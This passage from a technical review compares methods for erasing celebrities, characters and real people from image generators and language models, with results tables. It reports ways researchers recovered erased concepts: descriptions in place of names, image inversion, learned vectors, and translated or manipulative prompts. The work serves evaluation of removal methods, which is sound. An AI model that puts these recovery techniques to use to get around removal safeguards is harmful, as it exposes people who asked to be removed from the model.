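| CEASE | 3.5% | 65.9% | 26.2 |

Gradient projection helped over 12 removals, but after 100 it had preserved none of the celebrities it was meant to keep. Wu and colleagues ran the rival methods themselves, so different settings might have delayed the collapse. Sculpting Memory still followed ordinary captions well after losing practically every celebrity it was meant to keep, so testing only on ordinary captions would have missed the loss.

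SPEED's results suggest that removing concepts one after another does more harm than removing them all at once. When Li and colleagues used SPEED to remove 100 celebrities in one batch, the model kept about 95% of its original score on retained celebrities, and its CLIP score on ordinary captions hardly changed. In the sequential test, the model kept about 77%, and its CLIP score fell by more than four points. The two tests used different detectors and settings, so the comparison is only approximate.

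CEASE adds two safeguards to SPEED's formula. It leaves "person", the shared replacement, unchanged, and it steers new edits away from the directions of earlier ones. Either safeguard alone recovered most of the loss. Protecting "person" raised recognition of retained celebrities from 54.4% to 65.2%, avoiding earlier directions raised it to 63.7%, and both together raised it to 65.9%. Protecting "person" is therefore the better choice for a developer who can adopt only one. Lee and colleagues also found that, in methods that train the network, removing different targets changed the weights in very similar ways if the targets shared a replacement.

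The measured interference does not explain every failure. UCE ended with slightly less measured interference than CEASE on ordinary captions, but its pictures were far worse. One possible reason is that Wu and colleagues measured changes only in the value matrices $W_V$ of cross-attention, whereas UCE also edits the key matrices $W_K$.

CEASE also handled objects and characters fairly well. After 100 sequential removals, a classifier recognised removed concepts in 11.8% of their pictures and retained concepts in 71.0% of theirs, compared with about 80% for each group in the unedited model. Changing the order of the celebrity removals, tested with five random orders, had little effect on image quality. Each edit takes about 13 seconds, so 1,000 requests would take less than four hours, but the longest test included only 100 removals.

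The results were worse on Stable Diffusion v2.1, which has a different text encoder. CEASE left 34.2% of the pictures of removed celebrities recognisable, compared with 12.2% for SPEED. SPEED also preserved slightly more of the retained celebrities (72.0% against 69.6%). CEASE still changed other pictures less, but SPEED would have been better for a person who had asked for removal.

### Choosing a replacement for each prompt

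George, Murata and colleagues (2025), in *Locality-Aware Continual Unlearning for Diffusion Models*, argue that a fixed replacement such as "person" forces unnecessarily large edits. Their method, LACU, has a language model write ten alternatives to each prompt that keep the scene but leave out the target. If the target is "Apple", for instance, the logo on a laptop becomes that of "a tech company", and a sliced apple becomes "a sliced red fruit". LACU then picks the alternative that the image model already treats most like the original prompt:

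$$d(p_a,p_b)=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big\|\epsilon(z_k,t_k,p_a)-\epsilon(z_k,t_k,p_b)\big\|^2$$

The formula measures how far apart the model's noise predictions $\epsilon$ are when it receives the same noisy picture $z_k$ at step $t_k$ with each of the two prompts. LACU uses this distance to find the ten retained concepts closest to the target. During the edit, it trains the model to keep its earlier predictions for those concepts, a technique called replay, and penalises drift in the weights.

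The researchers removed ten targets from Stable Diffusion v1.5 one after another: Pikachu, Brad Pitt, Spiderman, Lionel Messi, Mickey Mouse, three everyday objects and two styles. They averaged the results over five different removal orders and used a vision-language model to evaluate the images.

| Method | Removal success after 10 | Related concepts kept after 1 | After 5 | After 10 | Unrelated concepts kept after 10 |
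|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACE | 97% | 69% | 6% | 3% | 2% |
| EraseFlow | 97% | 27% | 7% | 3% | 2% |
| UCE | 96% | 65% | 30% | 8% | 5% |
| Sculpting Memory | 73% | 70% | 72% | 58% | 67% |
| Gradient projection | 83% | 68% | 69% | 61% | 71% |
| LACU | 90% | 84% | 80% | 72% | 87% |

MACE did well when researchers removed 100 celebrities together, but here it kept almost nothing after five separate removals. A good score on a batch therefore doesn't show that a developer can use the same method repeatedly. EraseFlow had already lost most related concepts after one removal. Its 97% removal score after ten means little because by then the model could generate few other concepts either.

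Replay accounts for much of LACU's advantage. Without it, the model kept 39% of related concepts after ten removals, compared with 74% for the full method in the same test. When LACU chose replacements and neighbours by CLIP similarity instead of the model's own predictions, it kept 61%. These results suggest that a method can protect neighbours without bringing the target back, unlike in EraseBench, although LACU's removals still failed in about one case in ten. George and colleagues add that neighbours that share many visual features with the target, especially styles, remain difficult.

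LACU also chooses its replacements separately for each request. This matters if someone whose likeness was once used as a replacement later asks for removal, because a method with fixed replacements might then try to replace that person with themselves. However, each update takes about an hour on powerful hardware, so 1,000 requests would take around six weeks of continuous computing.

### Whether removals last

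In the tests with aggressive methods, earlier removals mostly lasted. After 100 edits with SPEED, the judge recognised almost none of the removed celebrities, whether they had been removed early or late. But the images generated in their place deteriorated. A prompt for Tom Cruise should have produced a generic portrait and instead produced noise, which the removal score counts as a success even though it is no use to the service's users.

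More conservative methods preserved other concepts better but removed their targets less reliably. In George and colleagues' test, Sculpting Memory's removal success fell from 96% after one removal to 64% after five, then rose to 73% after ten. These averages do not distinguish earlier targets that came back from later ones that the method never fully removed.

Ordinary fine-tuning could also restore a removed person. Developers train models on new pictures to improve them, and users train published models on their own subjects. The sequential tests do not measure this risk, because they follow each removal only with more removals.

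In one experiment, Lee and colleagues moved the weights gradually from the original model to the edited one and generated pictures along the way. For many concepts, the target stayed fully visible over most of the distance and then disappeared abruptly at a threshold. If an edit ends just past that threshold, a small later change in the wrong direction could unintentionally bring the target back. A developer should therefore repeat the removal tests after every update, not only after new requests.

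### Redoing the whole batch

The developer can avoid accumulated drift by keeping the original model and, each time a request arrives, removing all the concepts requested so far from it. Lee and colleagues found that this preserved other concepts much better than sequential removal, but called the amount of computation prohibitive. In their test with early stopping, removing one concept took 300 steps and removing six together took 2,100. Redoing the batch after each of the six requests would have taken 5,600 steps in total, compared with 2,100 for sequential removal, and the gap widens as the list grows.

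That objection applies mainly to methods that train the network. SPEED needs about five seconds to remove 100 celebrities, not counting the time to prepare its lists, so redoing the whole batch for each of 100 requests would take less than ten minutes. This is faster than 100 separate edits with CEASE. A developer who uses a closed-form method and still has the original weights therefore has little reason to build each edit on the last one.

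Slower methods can process requests in groups. Seo and colleagues' ETC took about eight hours to remove 2,072 concepts, so a company could rerun it every weekend. Even a monthly schedule might fit the GDPR's usual one-month deadline if the company blocked new names with a prompt filter until the next run. It is unsettled whether such a filter is enough.

Redoing all the removals as one batch avoids the harm caused by making them one after another, but a long list still causes harm. If the model has been published, people who downloaded last month's weights will not have this month's removals unless they download it again.

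## Experiments: reaching an entity by description instead of by name

Most of the removal tests described so far used prompts that named the target. But a model learns a character's look from whole captions, and a caption for a picture of Mario may mention his clothes, moustache and job as well as his name. The model learns to associate all of these words with his appearance. Suppose Mario appeared in 90% of the training pictures whose captions contained a certain combination of these words. A model that had learned that proportion would draw him about 90% of the time when a user typed that combination, even if the user only wanted a plumber.

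An edit that redirects the name leaves most of these associations in place. UCE, for example, changes the response to "overalls" only to the extent that the vector for "overalls" overlaps with the one for "Mario", and the rest of the network can still draw his face and costume.

Descriptions probably work better for characters than for people, because a dozen words can specify a costume but rarely describe a face precisely enough to identify one actor. But a prompt can also identify someone by a role or an achievement. Pham and colleagues note that Barack Obama's place in history identifies him as clearly as his name does.

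### Finding the words tied to a character

He and colleagues carried out the founding study of this problem in 2024. They chose 50 popular characters from 18 studios and subsidiaries, including Batman, Elsa and Pikachu, and ran most of their tests on Playground v2.5, an open image model. Their first measure, DETECT, is the number of characters that GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can interpret pictures, recognised in the output. The second, CONS, measures whether the picture still shows the general kind of thing the user asked for:

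$$\text{CONS}=\frac{1}{50}\sum_{C}P\big(\text{yes}\mid \text{the picture for } C \text{ shows } s(C)\big)$$

Here $s(C)$ is a generic description of character $C$, such as "a cartoon mouse" for Mickey Mouse. A program that answers questions about pictures estimates the probability. The model scored about 0.75 when given the characters' names, so a score near that is high. It scored 0.33 when the researchers scrambled three letters of each name.

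To find the words most closely tied to each character, the researchers had GPT-4 write 50 candidate keywords, then ranked them in several ways, such as by how close each keyword's text vector was to the name's, or by how often the keyword and the name appeared together in a large text collection. For most list lengths, the best ranking came from LAION-2B, a huge collection of captioned web pictures. Text-only collections were less useful. This supports the explanation from captions, because the most effective words were those that had accompanied pictures of the character.

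The model produced about 30 of the 50 characters when prompted with their names. It produced 21 to 24 from descriptions of about 60 words that left out the name, and about 20 from five LAION keywords per character. With 50 keywords per character, it produced about 30, so enough associated words can work as well as a name.

Misspelled names worked much less well. When the researchers replaced one random letter in each name, the model produced eight characters, and when they replaced three letters, it produced one. On this model, a filter that listed every misspelling but ignored descriptions would have addressed the smaller risk. Services that use a language model to rewrite prompts may be more vulnerable to misspellings, because the language model could correct them.

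### What rewriting and negative prompts achieved

He and colleagues then tested two defences that leave the model's weights unchanged. They simulated ChatGPT's prompt rewriting with GPT-4 and added negative prompts containing the character's name, its keywords or both. The table shows averages over three runs in which the original prompt was the character's name.

| Negative prompt | Characters detected, original prompt | Characters detected, rewritten prompt | CONS, original prompt | CONS, rewritten prompt |
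|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3 | 14.3 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| "Copyrighted character" | 30.3 | 17.3 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| The character's name | 23.7 | 7.7 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Name and ten keywords | 20.7 | 4.3 | 0.72 | 0.81 |

Rewriting the prompts alone roughly halved the number of characters generated. The rewritten prompts that still produced the character contained more of its top five LAION keywords (0.67 on average, against 0.39 for those that did not), so some rewrites had probably replaced the name with a description that also produced the character. A general instruction to avoid copyrighted characters had no effect, which is unsurprising because copyright status is not visible in a picture.

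Combining rewriting with a detailed negative prompt reduced the count from 30 to about four, while CONS rose slightly. The combination also worked on three other open image models, leaving two to five characters. It was less effective on VideoFusion, a video model, where 11 of 28 remained.

These results are for users who type the name, whom a simple name filter could also have stopped. Using the name as a negative prompt, without any rewriting, also helps when users describe the character instead, but many characters still appear. It reduced the number of characters from 21 to 10 with 60-word descriptions and from 28 to 21 with 20 keywords, while CONS hardly changed.

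He and colleagues also tested two ways of detecting requests that need such a negative prompt, on 200 character descriptions and 200 ordinary prompts. A language model detected 93.7% of the descriptions and wrongly flagged 3.3% of the ordinary prompts. A search tool that compared each prompt with a database of descriptions detected 91.3% and wrongly flagged 4.4%.

Most requests to a real service have nothing to do with protected characters, so even with these low error rates, wrong flags could outnumber correct ones. If one prompt in 100 described such a character, the language model would correctly flag about 94 of every 10,000 prompts and wrongly flag about 330. Those wrong flags may be acceptable if a flag only adds a negative prompt, but not if it leads to a refusal. The rate of wrong flags could also be higher in practice, because the researchers chose ordinary prompts that were unlikely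 to raise copyright issues. A real service would receive more borderline requests, such as one for an original superhero in a cape.

Commercial services have a similar weakness. *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* (2026) reports that most of them refuse prompts that name a character or brand more often than prompts that only describe it.

### Describing Mario to a model that has erased him

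Pham and colleagues tested whether changing the weights does better. They erased Mario from Stable Diffusion with five methods and generated 1,000 pictures from prompts at five levels of complexity. The simplest prompts contained little more than his name. The next three levels added an action, then an object, then another character. Only the last level described him without using his name.

A vision-language model compared each picture with a reference picture of Mario and rated the resemblance from 0 to 4. The table gives the average ratings as percentages, not the share of pictures in which Mario was recognisable. The last column gives the same rating for ten other characters that the image generator was still meant to produce. AP, AGE and ACE are newer methods that, like ESD, fine-tune the network.

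| Method | Simple prompt with name | Name and another character | Description only | Other characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 9.6% | 17.3% | 77.3% | 94.8% |
| ESD | 9.8% | 17.9% | 48.5% | 72.2% |
| AP | 6.1% | 15.1% | 38.1% | 74.0% |
| AGE | 7.4% | 11.9% | 15.4% | 70.8% |
| ACE | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.4% | 89.2% |

UCE mostly removed Mario from prompts that named him, but a description still produced a close likeness. The average over all five levels, 21.8%, could hide this difference. UCE was also less effective when prompts mentioned another character. Resemblance rose from 2.5% for prompts about Mario and an object to 17.3% for prompts about Mario and another character, such as Princess Peach. This is probably because captions often mention the two together, so her name partly evokes him too.

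ACE is an important exception, since it almost entirely removed Mario from images generated with prompts that described him without naming him, and it preserved the other characters well. However, the description test used 200 variations of a single basic prompt, so ACE might do worse with other wordings. The ten retained characters included Batman, Nemo and Sonic but no other plumber, so the test does not show whether ACE also damaged generic plumbers. ACE was also the least effective of the five methods at removing celebrities. After ten celebrities were erased, the average resemblance was 29.5% with ACE and 4.5% with UCE.

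The paper's own proposal, Diversified Unlearning, trains each method on many prompts instead of a single keyword. For Mario, a language model wrote 20 prompts that placed him in different situations. Closed-form methods such as UCE have no training prompts to vary, so Pham and colleagues instead blend a little of some related vectors, such as those for "plumber" and "character", into the name's vector:

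$$c_{\text{mix}}=\alpha\,c_{\text{name}}+(1-\alpha)\,\bar c_{\text{related}},\qquad \alpha=0.999$$

The share for related words is deliberately tiny. In a test with ten celebrities, lowering $\alpha$ to 0.9 barely improved removal but nearly halved the resemblance score for celebrities the model was meant to keep, from 24.4% to 13.1%.

Varied prompts made removal more reliable when the name was present. Averaged over all five levels, resemblance to Mario fell from 12.7% to 8.6% with AP and from 11.0% to 6.0% with AGE. The results for descriptions alone were mixed. Resemblance fell from 38.1% to 33.8% with AP and from 15.4% to 9.4% with AGE, but it rose from 48.5% to 59.1% with ESD, from 77.3% to 84.6% with UCE and from 1.4% to 5.3% with ACE. A plausible explanation is that the extra training prompts still contained Mario's name, so the model learned to suppress the name in more situations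 but not to stop responding to his moustache and clothes.

The celebrity tests do not show whether a description can bring back an erased person, because all the example prompts name the person. The prompts had eight levels, from bare names to close-ups and full-body photographs. After the removal of ten celebrities, varied training more than halved the average resemblance, from 11.8% to 5.5% with ESD and from 29.5% to 13.5% with ACE. The original versions of ESD, AP and AGE did better on the simplest prompts, which resembled their training prompts, but worse on more complex ones.

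### Inputs other than words

Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *M-ErasureBench*, tested two kinds of input other than written prompts on Stable Diffusion v1.4. The first is a new text vector learned from a reference picture, as in personalisation. The second is the noise from which the model would reproduce a given picture, found by running the denoising process backwards, which is known as inversion. The user can compute either with the erased model or, without access to it, with the original. The table shows how often a detector found the erased concept in the resulting images. The inversion rows used an empty prompt.

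| Input | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text prompt with the name | 26.5% | 18.5% | 15.0% |
| Vector learned with the original model | 41.2% | 35.7% | 12.4% |
| Vector learned with the erased model | 91.1% | 90.4% | 56.0% |
| Inversion with the original model | 57.3% | 95.2% | 79.0% |
| Inversion with the erased model | 92.9% | 94.9% | 94.4% |

Weng and colleagues conclude that the methods disrupt the link between words and pictures without fully removing the concept. The learned vectors are good evidence for this. The inversion results are harder to interpret, because inversion is designed to reproduce whatever picture it starts from, and might do so even with a model that had never learned the concept. The targets were ten ordinary kinds of object, such as aeroplanes and cats, so the rates may differ for people and characters.

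Inversion still matters because many editing tools start from a picture. Someone who wants to put an actor in a fake scene may already have a photograph of her, and erasing her name from the model may not prevent the edit. Weng and colleagues propose a defence that uses the attention scores to find where the target is forming in the picture and replaces that area with fresh noise. The defence reduced the rates in the last row of the table to between 35% and 54%.

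*Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also reports that a model can pass tests that use standard prompts and still produce the erased concept from other inputs.

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VisualErase*, tested the erasure of a real person, the singer Taylor Swift. One method they compared, STEREO, repeatedly searches for text vectors that still produce the target, then removes them together. After STEREO erased Swift, neither ordinary prompts nor six kinds of search for alternative prompts and vectors produced her likeness, but an inversion-based attack succeeded in 94% of cases.

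VisualErase tries to remove the model's ability to draw the target, whatever the prompt. For Swift, the researchers prepared 50 pairs of pictures. Each pair consisted of a picture of her and an edited copy with the face of an invented person but the same pose, clothes and background. They then trained the model to turn a noisy version of the first picture into the second. If $z_t$ is the noisy picture and $z_{\text{edited}}$ is the edited copy, the network should predict the noise

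$$\epsilon_{\text{target}}=\frac{z_t-\alpha_t\,z_{\text{edited}}}{\sigma_t}$$

where $\alpha_t$ and $\sigma_t$ set the proportions of picture and noise at step $t$. Removing this noise from $z_t$ gives the edited copy. The model trains on this target both with the original prompt and with an empty one.

With VisualErase, the inversion attack succeeded in only 6% of cases, and no text-based attack succeeded in more than 8%. Training with an empty prompt seems to have been the crucial part. In a separate test on Van Gogh's style, inversion succeeded in 66% of cases after training with prompts alone, 2% after training with an empty prompt alone, and 0% after training with both.

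A method that changes how the model draws a face, whatever the prompt, should in principle also stop plain descriptions from producing that face. This remains a prediction, because the text-based attacks used optimised prompts and vectors rather than plain descriptions. The evidence also covers only one celebrity. Xiang and colleagues checked for side effects with ordinary captions, which would not reveal damage to images of singers who resemble Swift.

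### Are single entities easier to remove than whole categories?

In *Prototype-Guided Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue that existing methods erase specific targets such as Pikachu or Elon Musk well but fail on broad ones such as violence. A name or a concrete description represents Pikachu well, but violence includes gunfights, riots and bloodshed, and no single direction in the space of text vectors covers them all.

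Nguyen, Tran and Pham (2025) argue in *SuMa* that specific targets are especially difficult because they are so similar to things the model should keep. Replacing nudity with clothing makes an obvious difference, but replacing the internet celebrity Grumpy Cat with any other cat makes a much smaller one.

They also found that even a single entity is represented by several directions. When they erased one learned vector for a target, similar vectors also stopped producing it, but a new search found a quite different vector that still did. When they erased two such vectors together, attacks still succeeded 85% of the time, and erasing three reduced this to 3%. Their method, SuMa, therefore collects several vectors for the target and maps all of them to a nearby concept, such as an ordinary cat.

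The next table shows their results for three celebrities (David Beckham, Elon Musk and Adam Lambert) and three other targets (Grumpy Cat, Mickey Mouse and R2-D2). The recovery rate is the share of pictures in which the target reappeared after an attacker learned a new vector for it from pictures. A lower FID again means better ordinary pictures.

| Method | Celebrities: recovery | Celebrities: FID | Other targets: recovery | Other targets: FID |
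|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 91% | 17.0 | 97% | 17.0 |
| MACE | 89% | 16.7 | 97% | 16.9 |
| STEREO | 2% | 26.3 | 3% | 27.0 |
| SuMa | 9% | 17.9 | 17% | 22.3 |

Cai and colleagues test whether a method suppresses the target in ordinary prompts, while Nguyen and colleagues test whether someone who can use the model's weights can bring the target back, and how much preventing this reduces picture quality. MACE can therefore succeed at removing 100 celebrities in the first test and fail on three in the second.

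Cai and colleagues also used different kinds of prompt for entities and categories. They tested categories with 4,703 prompts from real users, who can express violence in many ways, but tested characters and other specific targets with 50 prompt templates. Part of the apparent difference may therefore come from how much the wording varied. When Pham and colleagues varied the wording for Mario, most methods missed him too.

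Xiang and colleagues attacked the same methods with both kinds of target, which allows a more direct comparison. With ordinary prompts, ESD reduced Swift's recognition rate from 100% to 38% and the nudity rate from 35.6% to 2.5%. Two methods that search for effective prompts then recovered Swift in 98% of cases but nudity in fewer than 6%. For ESD at least, the single person was much harder to remove than the category. STEREO, however, resisted the same searches almost perfectly for both. Overall, the evidence suggests that entities are easy to remove only in the sense that most methods can block short prompts that use the name.

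Cai and colleagues' method may still be useful for entities. It learns several "prototypes" of a concept from pictures that do and don't show it, and turns each prototype into a negative prompt. For each request, it applies the negative prompt of the closest prototype if the similarity exceeds a threshold. Because the method does not look for a name, it could also respond to descriptions. A service would have to choose the threshold carefully, since a low one would also affect innocent prompts.

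### What a wider restriction also blocks

Each part of a character's description is usually generic. Many plumbers wear overalls, and many heroes wear capes. A service that refused every prompt that could produce Mario would also refuse some people who only wanted a plumber. Such mistaken refusals would be rare for prompts that specify his whole costume, because few other characters fit it. They would be much more common for prompts with only two or three keywords, because the user may have no particular character in mind.

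Users lose less when a system changes the picture than when it refuses the prompt. In tests by He and colleagues, a negative prompt containing the character's name halved the number of characters that 60-word descriptions produced, and CONS stayed at 0.78. But CONS only checks for general traits, so a picture could score well after losing details that the user wanted. *Copyright Infringement Risk Reduction via Chain-of-Thought and Task Instruction Prompting* (2025) also examines how reducing infringement can make pictures less relevant to the prompt. It mentions "genericization", which produces the most general picture possible. That would suit someone who wants any plumber, but not someone designing an original plumber with a distinctive costume.

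A service that checks finished pictures doesn't have to ban ordinary words, but it has to decide how much resemblance to a protected character is too much. A strict limit would block original heroes who happen to share a mask and colour scheme with a famous one, while a lenient limit would let through slightly altered copies. Choosing a limit gets harder as the list of protected characters grows, because thousands of characters together use most of the common combinations of cape, mask and colour.

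Erasure involves the same trade-off. In the Mario test, UCE was the best at preserving other characters but the worst at stopping descriptions from producing Mario. A developer could add descriptions of Mario to the erasure targets, but this might also damage pictures of generic plumbers, much as erasing "cat" damaged pictures of tigers in EraseBench. ACE's result suggests that the trade-off may be less severe for a character with a very distinctive costume, though confirming this would require a test with similar characters.

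Blocking descriptions of a real person can also affect people who look like her. A name filter can usually distinguish an actor from a lookalike, but a description of the actor's face may fit both. If the model stops drawing that face in response to any description, the lookalike may no longer be able to use the model to make pictures of herself.

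## Experiments: making a language model forget a person

Researchers can check whether an image model still depicts an actor by looking for her face in its images. A language model may hold hundreds of facts about her, and any of them could appear in an answer to a question that never mentions her name. In early unlearning research, researchers mostly removed particular passages. Entity-level unlearning is meant to remove everything the model has learned about one person, although nobody has a list of what that includes.

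### The missing list

Ma, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Entity-Level Unlearning for Large Language Models*, distinguish the target set, which is everything the model knows about the person, from the forget set, which is the texts or questions that the developer trains the model to forget. A removal request concerns the target set, but the developer can only work with the forget set and hope that the effect spreads.

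The missing facts are hard to trace in the training data, because one fact may come from many documents, some of which never name the person, and outsiders usually cannot see the data. The developer could ask the actor for a list, but she would then have to hand over the information she wants removed. A malicious user could also submit facts about somebody else, as Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Anchors to Supervision*.

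Another option is to question the model. Ma and colleagues had a model write questions about an invented author, answer them, and keep only the answers it repeatedly confirmed. Ten question-answer pairs scored 0.21 for overlap with the author's full profile. Forty pairs scored 0.41, but collecting them took about 36 rounds of questioning, compared with one round for ten pairs. New facts became harder to find because the model increasingly repeated itself.

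### Three ways to train facts away

**Gradient ascent** reverses ordinary training, so each step makes a text $y$ less likely after a prompt $x$. It is hard to target at one person because most words in a text about a person have nothing to do with them. *Who's Harry Potter?* (Eldan and Russinovich, 2023) gives the example of Harry introducing himself with "My name is". Penalising the word "Harry" there mostly makes the model worse at handling introductions in general. Gradient ascent also has no natural stopping point, so the model eventually produces nonsense.

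**Preference-style losses** adapt a technique that trains models to prefer some answers over others. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) uses only the answers to avoid. If $p_0$ is the original model's probability for a text and $p_\theta$ is the current one, training minimises

$$L_{\text{NPO}}=-\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(-\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_0(y\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

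where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Differentiating this gives the gradient-ascent step multiplied by

$$\frac{2r^{\beta}}{1+r^{\beta}},\qquad r=\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_0(y\mid x)}$$

At the start $r=1$, so the step has full strength. With $\beta=0.1$, a common setting, it falls to 18% of full strength once the text is ten billion times less likely than at the start. Halving the probability of each token in a 33-token passage is almost enough to reach that point. NPO therefore takes smaller steps on passages it has already suppressed, and the model takes longer to collapse.

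**Replacement answers** are text the model is trained to produce in place of what it learned about the person. The simplest version trains it to answer "I do not know" to questions about the person. Other versions use invented facts, or the text that a model trained without any text about the person would probably have produced.

Developers can combine any of these methods with ordinary training on a retain set, which contains texts the model should still handle well. They can also leave the weights alone and tell the model in its prompt to act as if it knew nothing about the person.

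### Harry Potter, 2023

Eldan and Russinovich made the first well-known attempt to remove a whole fictional world from a language model. They trained Llama 2, a small open model with 7 billion parameters, to continue passages from the Harry Potter books as though it had never been trained on them. To find these continuations, they had GPT-4 list about 1,500 distinctive terms from the books and generic substitutes for them, such as "Skyball" for Quidditch. They then replaced the terms in each passage and recorded what the model predicted next.

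They also trained a second copy of the model further on the books, so that it became even more likely to continue in their style. The final prediction combined the two:

$$v_{\text{generic}}=v_{\text{base}}-\alpha\,\text{ReLU}(v_{\text{reinforced}}-v_{\text{base}})$$

Each $v$ contains one score per possible next token, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so the formula lowers the score of every token that the extra training made more likely. The developers then trained the original model to make these generic predictions when given the original passages.

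This took about one hour on one graphics card. On 300 prompts designed to draw out knowledge of the books, the model's familiarity score fell from 0.290 to 0.007, while its results on general benchmarks fell only slightly. Asked who Harry Potter is, the model described him as a British actor, writer and director. In the examples that *The Frontier of Data Erasure* (2024) collects, it also denied that J. K. Rowling had written the series. A false biography may be harmless when it is about a fictional character, but for a real person who had complained about inaccurate statements, the method would have replaced them with new inaccurate statements.

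Later tests found much of the knowledge still there. In *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) asked the model trivia questions instead of having it continue passages. The model answered short questions slightly better than the original Llama 2. They also trained simple classifiers on the model's internal activations, which found the right answer to easy questions as often as they did in the original model. The unlearning had mainly changed how the model continued stories, which the training had targeted and the familiarity score measured.

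Prompts designed to get around the model's restrictions recovered a little knowledge of the books, as did a summary of the plot. When Lynch and colleagues translated the prompts into Spanish and Russian, the unlearned model was still less familiar with the books than the original, although the original also did badly. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024), by contrast, reports that questions in Russian easily produced basic facts about the characters. The unlearned model had also become less familiar with related subjects, including English mythology and the production of the films.

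### Invented authors

*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) contains 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors. Researchers train a model on all 200, then try to make it forget two, ten or 20 of them. Because the authors are invented, researchers can compare the result with a reference model trained only on the remaining authors, which has never encountered the others.

TOFU's main measure, forget quality, compares how strongly each model favours a reworded correct answer over wrong ones. It is the p-value of a statistical test for a difference between the two models, so a value near 1 means the test found no sign of a difference. Because the correct answers are reworded, a model cannot pass just by avoiding the original phrasing. But removing two authors involves only 40 questions, and differences are harder to detect in such a small sample.

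None of the first methods that Maini and colleagues tried made the model forget effectively. Progress was quick on the smallest task, forgetting two authors. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reports a forget quality of 0.99 on it, with almost no loss of general performance. Removing more authors was harder, and *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (2024) found that gradient ascent quickly damaged the model when used to remove 10 or 20.

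In these tests, the developer was given every fact to be removed. When Ma and colleagues removed one author with NPO and a retain set, forget quality was 0.53 with the complete list of facts but only 0.09 with a list the model had generated. They also found that facts from a short round of extra training are more fragile than facts from the original training. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the de facto testbed for the field, but success on it is fairly weak evidence that a model can be made to forget a film star who appears thousands of times in its training data.

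### Two hundred famous people

*RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) tests unlearning on real people instead. It covers 200 of the most famous, including Stephen King, and gives each unlearning method only a person's name and a brief description. The model then writes texts about the person, and these serve as the material to be unlearned. The main experiment tried to remove one person at a time from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and averaged the results over 100 people.

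The table shows how much of the correct answer appeared in the model's response, on a scale from 0 to 100. "Attack questions" include nine kinds of indirect or manipulative prompt, such as describing the person and asking for the name, asking in another language, or offering several answers to choose from. Neighbours are people and things closely connected to the target.

| Method | Direct questions | Attack questions | Fill in the blank | Questions about neighbours |
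|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76.4 | 77.7 | 85.9 | 85.3 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 1.9 | 10.3 | 26.2 | 46.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 31.6 | 46.7 | 39.1 | 73.6 |
| NPO | 21.0 | 24.8 | 33.4 | 69.9 |
| Training to refuse | 13.4 | 22.8 | 72.7 | 45.6 |

Training the model to refuse taught it to reject a certain kind of question, but it still held most of the facts. The method looks effective if users ask direct questions, but when the researchers gave the model a sentence from the person's Wikipedia page with a word missing, it usually supplied the word. The refusals also spread to neighbours. The score on questions about them fell by almost half, while the score on filling in blanks about them fell only from 95.6 to 86.9.

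NPO did better on the fill-in-the-blank questions, and the model still answered most questions about neighbours. The simple instruction reduced direct answers most of all on Llama 3, but on the smaller Phi-3 it only lowered the score from 47.4 to 34.6, and training to refuse had almost no effect. A company could not assume that a method that works on one model will work on its successor.

### Twenty people and their neighbours

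RWKU has about 66 test questions per person, which leaves many facts unchecked. *OPT-OUT* (Choi, Rim and colleagues, 2024) covers fewer people in more depth. Its dataset, ELUDe, has 20 people, with about 780 questions on each that GPT-4o wrote from the person's Wikipedia page. It also has questions about 144 neighbours, people whose pages link to a target's page and are linked from it.

Their method, Opt-Out, adds two terms to NPO. The first trains the model in the ordinary way on the neighbours and on general instructions. The second penalises changes to the weights, using an approximation of the Wasserstein distance, which measures the least total movement needed to turn one set of numbers into another. The results below are averages over five people, removed one at a time from Llama 3.1. Forget quality here combines three measures of whether the model still gives or favours the right answer,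 and the original model already scores 45.5 before any removal.

| Method | Forget quality | Retain quality | General benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.5 | 51.2 | 64.7 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 64.8 | 51.3 | 63.9 |
| NPO alone | 89.7 | 0.0 | 37.5 |
| NPO with retain set | 82.6 | 46.6 | 62.8 |
| Opt-Out | 87.8 | 46.6 | 63.3 |

Used by itself, NPO had the best forget quality because it ruined the model. Most of the model's recovery came from adding the retain set, and Opt-Out's penalty then improved forgetting by about five points. With several methods, leaving the neighbours out of the retain set made retain quality much worse but hardly affected the general benchmarks.

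Opt-Out's forget quality also stayed high against RWKU's nine kinds of attack question. But Choi and colleagues warn that the model may answer questions about a removed person with gibberish, and suggest replacing such output with a standard refusal.

### Forgetting one Steve McQueen

Suppose that the British film director Steve McQueen asked a company to remove him from its chatbot. He shares his name with the late American star of *Bullitt*. The model would then have to treat closely related questions differently:

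| Question | Should the model still answer? |
|---|---|
| Who directed *12 Years a Slave*? | No |
| Which film director won the Turner Prize in 1999? | No |
| Who played Solomon Northup in *12 Years a Slave*? | Yes, Chiwetel Ejiofor |
| Who starred in *Bullitt*? | Yes, the other Steve McQueen |
| What do *Hunger* and *Shame* have in common? | In part: both star Michael Fassbender, but the director is also the same |

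The second question doesn't contain his name, so a filter on his name would miss it. Gradient ascent on a sentence such as "*12 Years a Slave*, directed by Steve McQueen, stars Chiwetel Ejiofor" would also make Ejiofor's name less likely. Training only on the words that answer a question about the director would avoid some of this damage, and a retain set with questions about the cast should prevent more of it. Under RWKU, a model made to forget Stephen King should likewise forget who wrote *The Shining* but remember who played Jack Torrance in the film.

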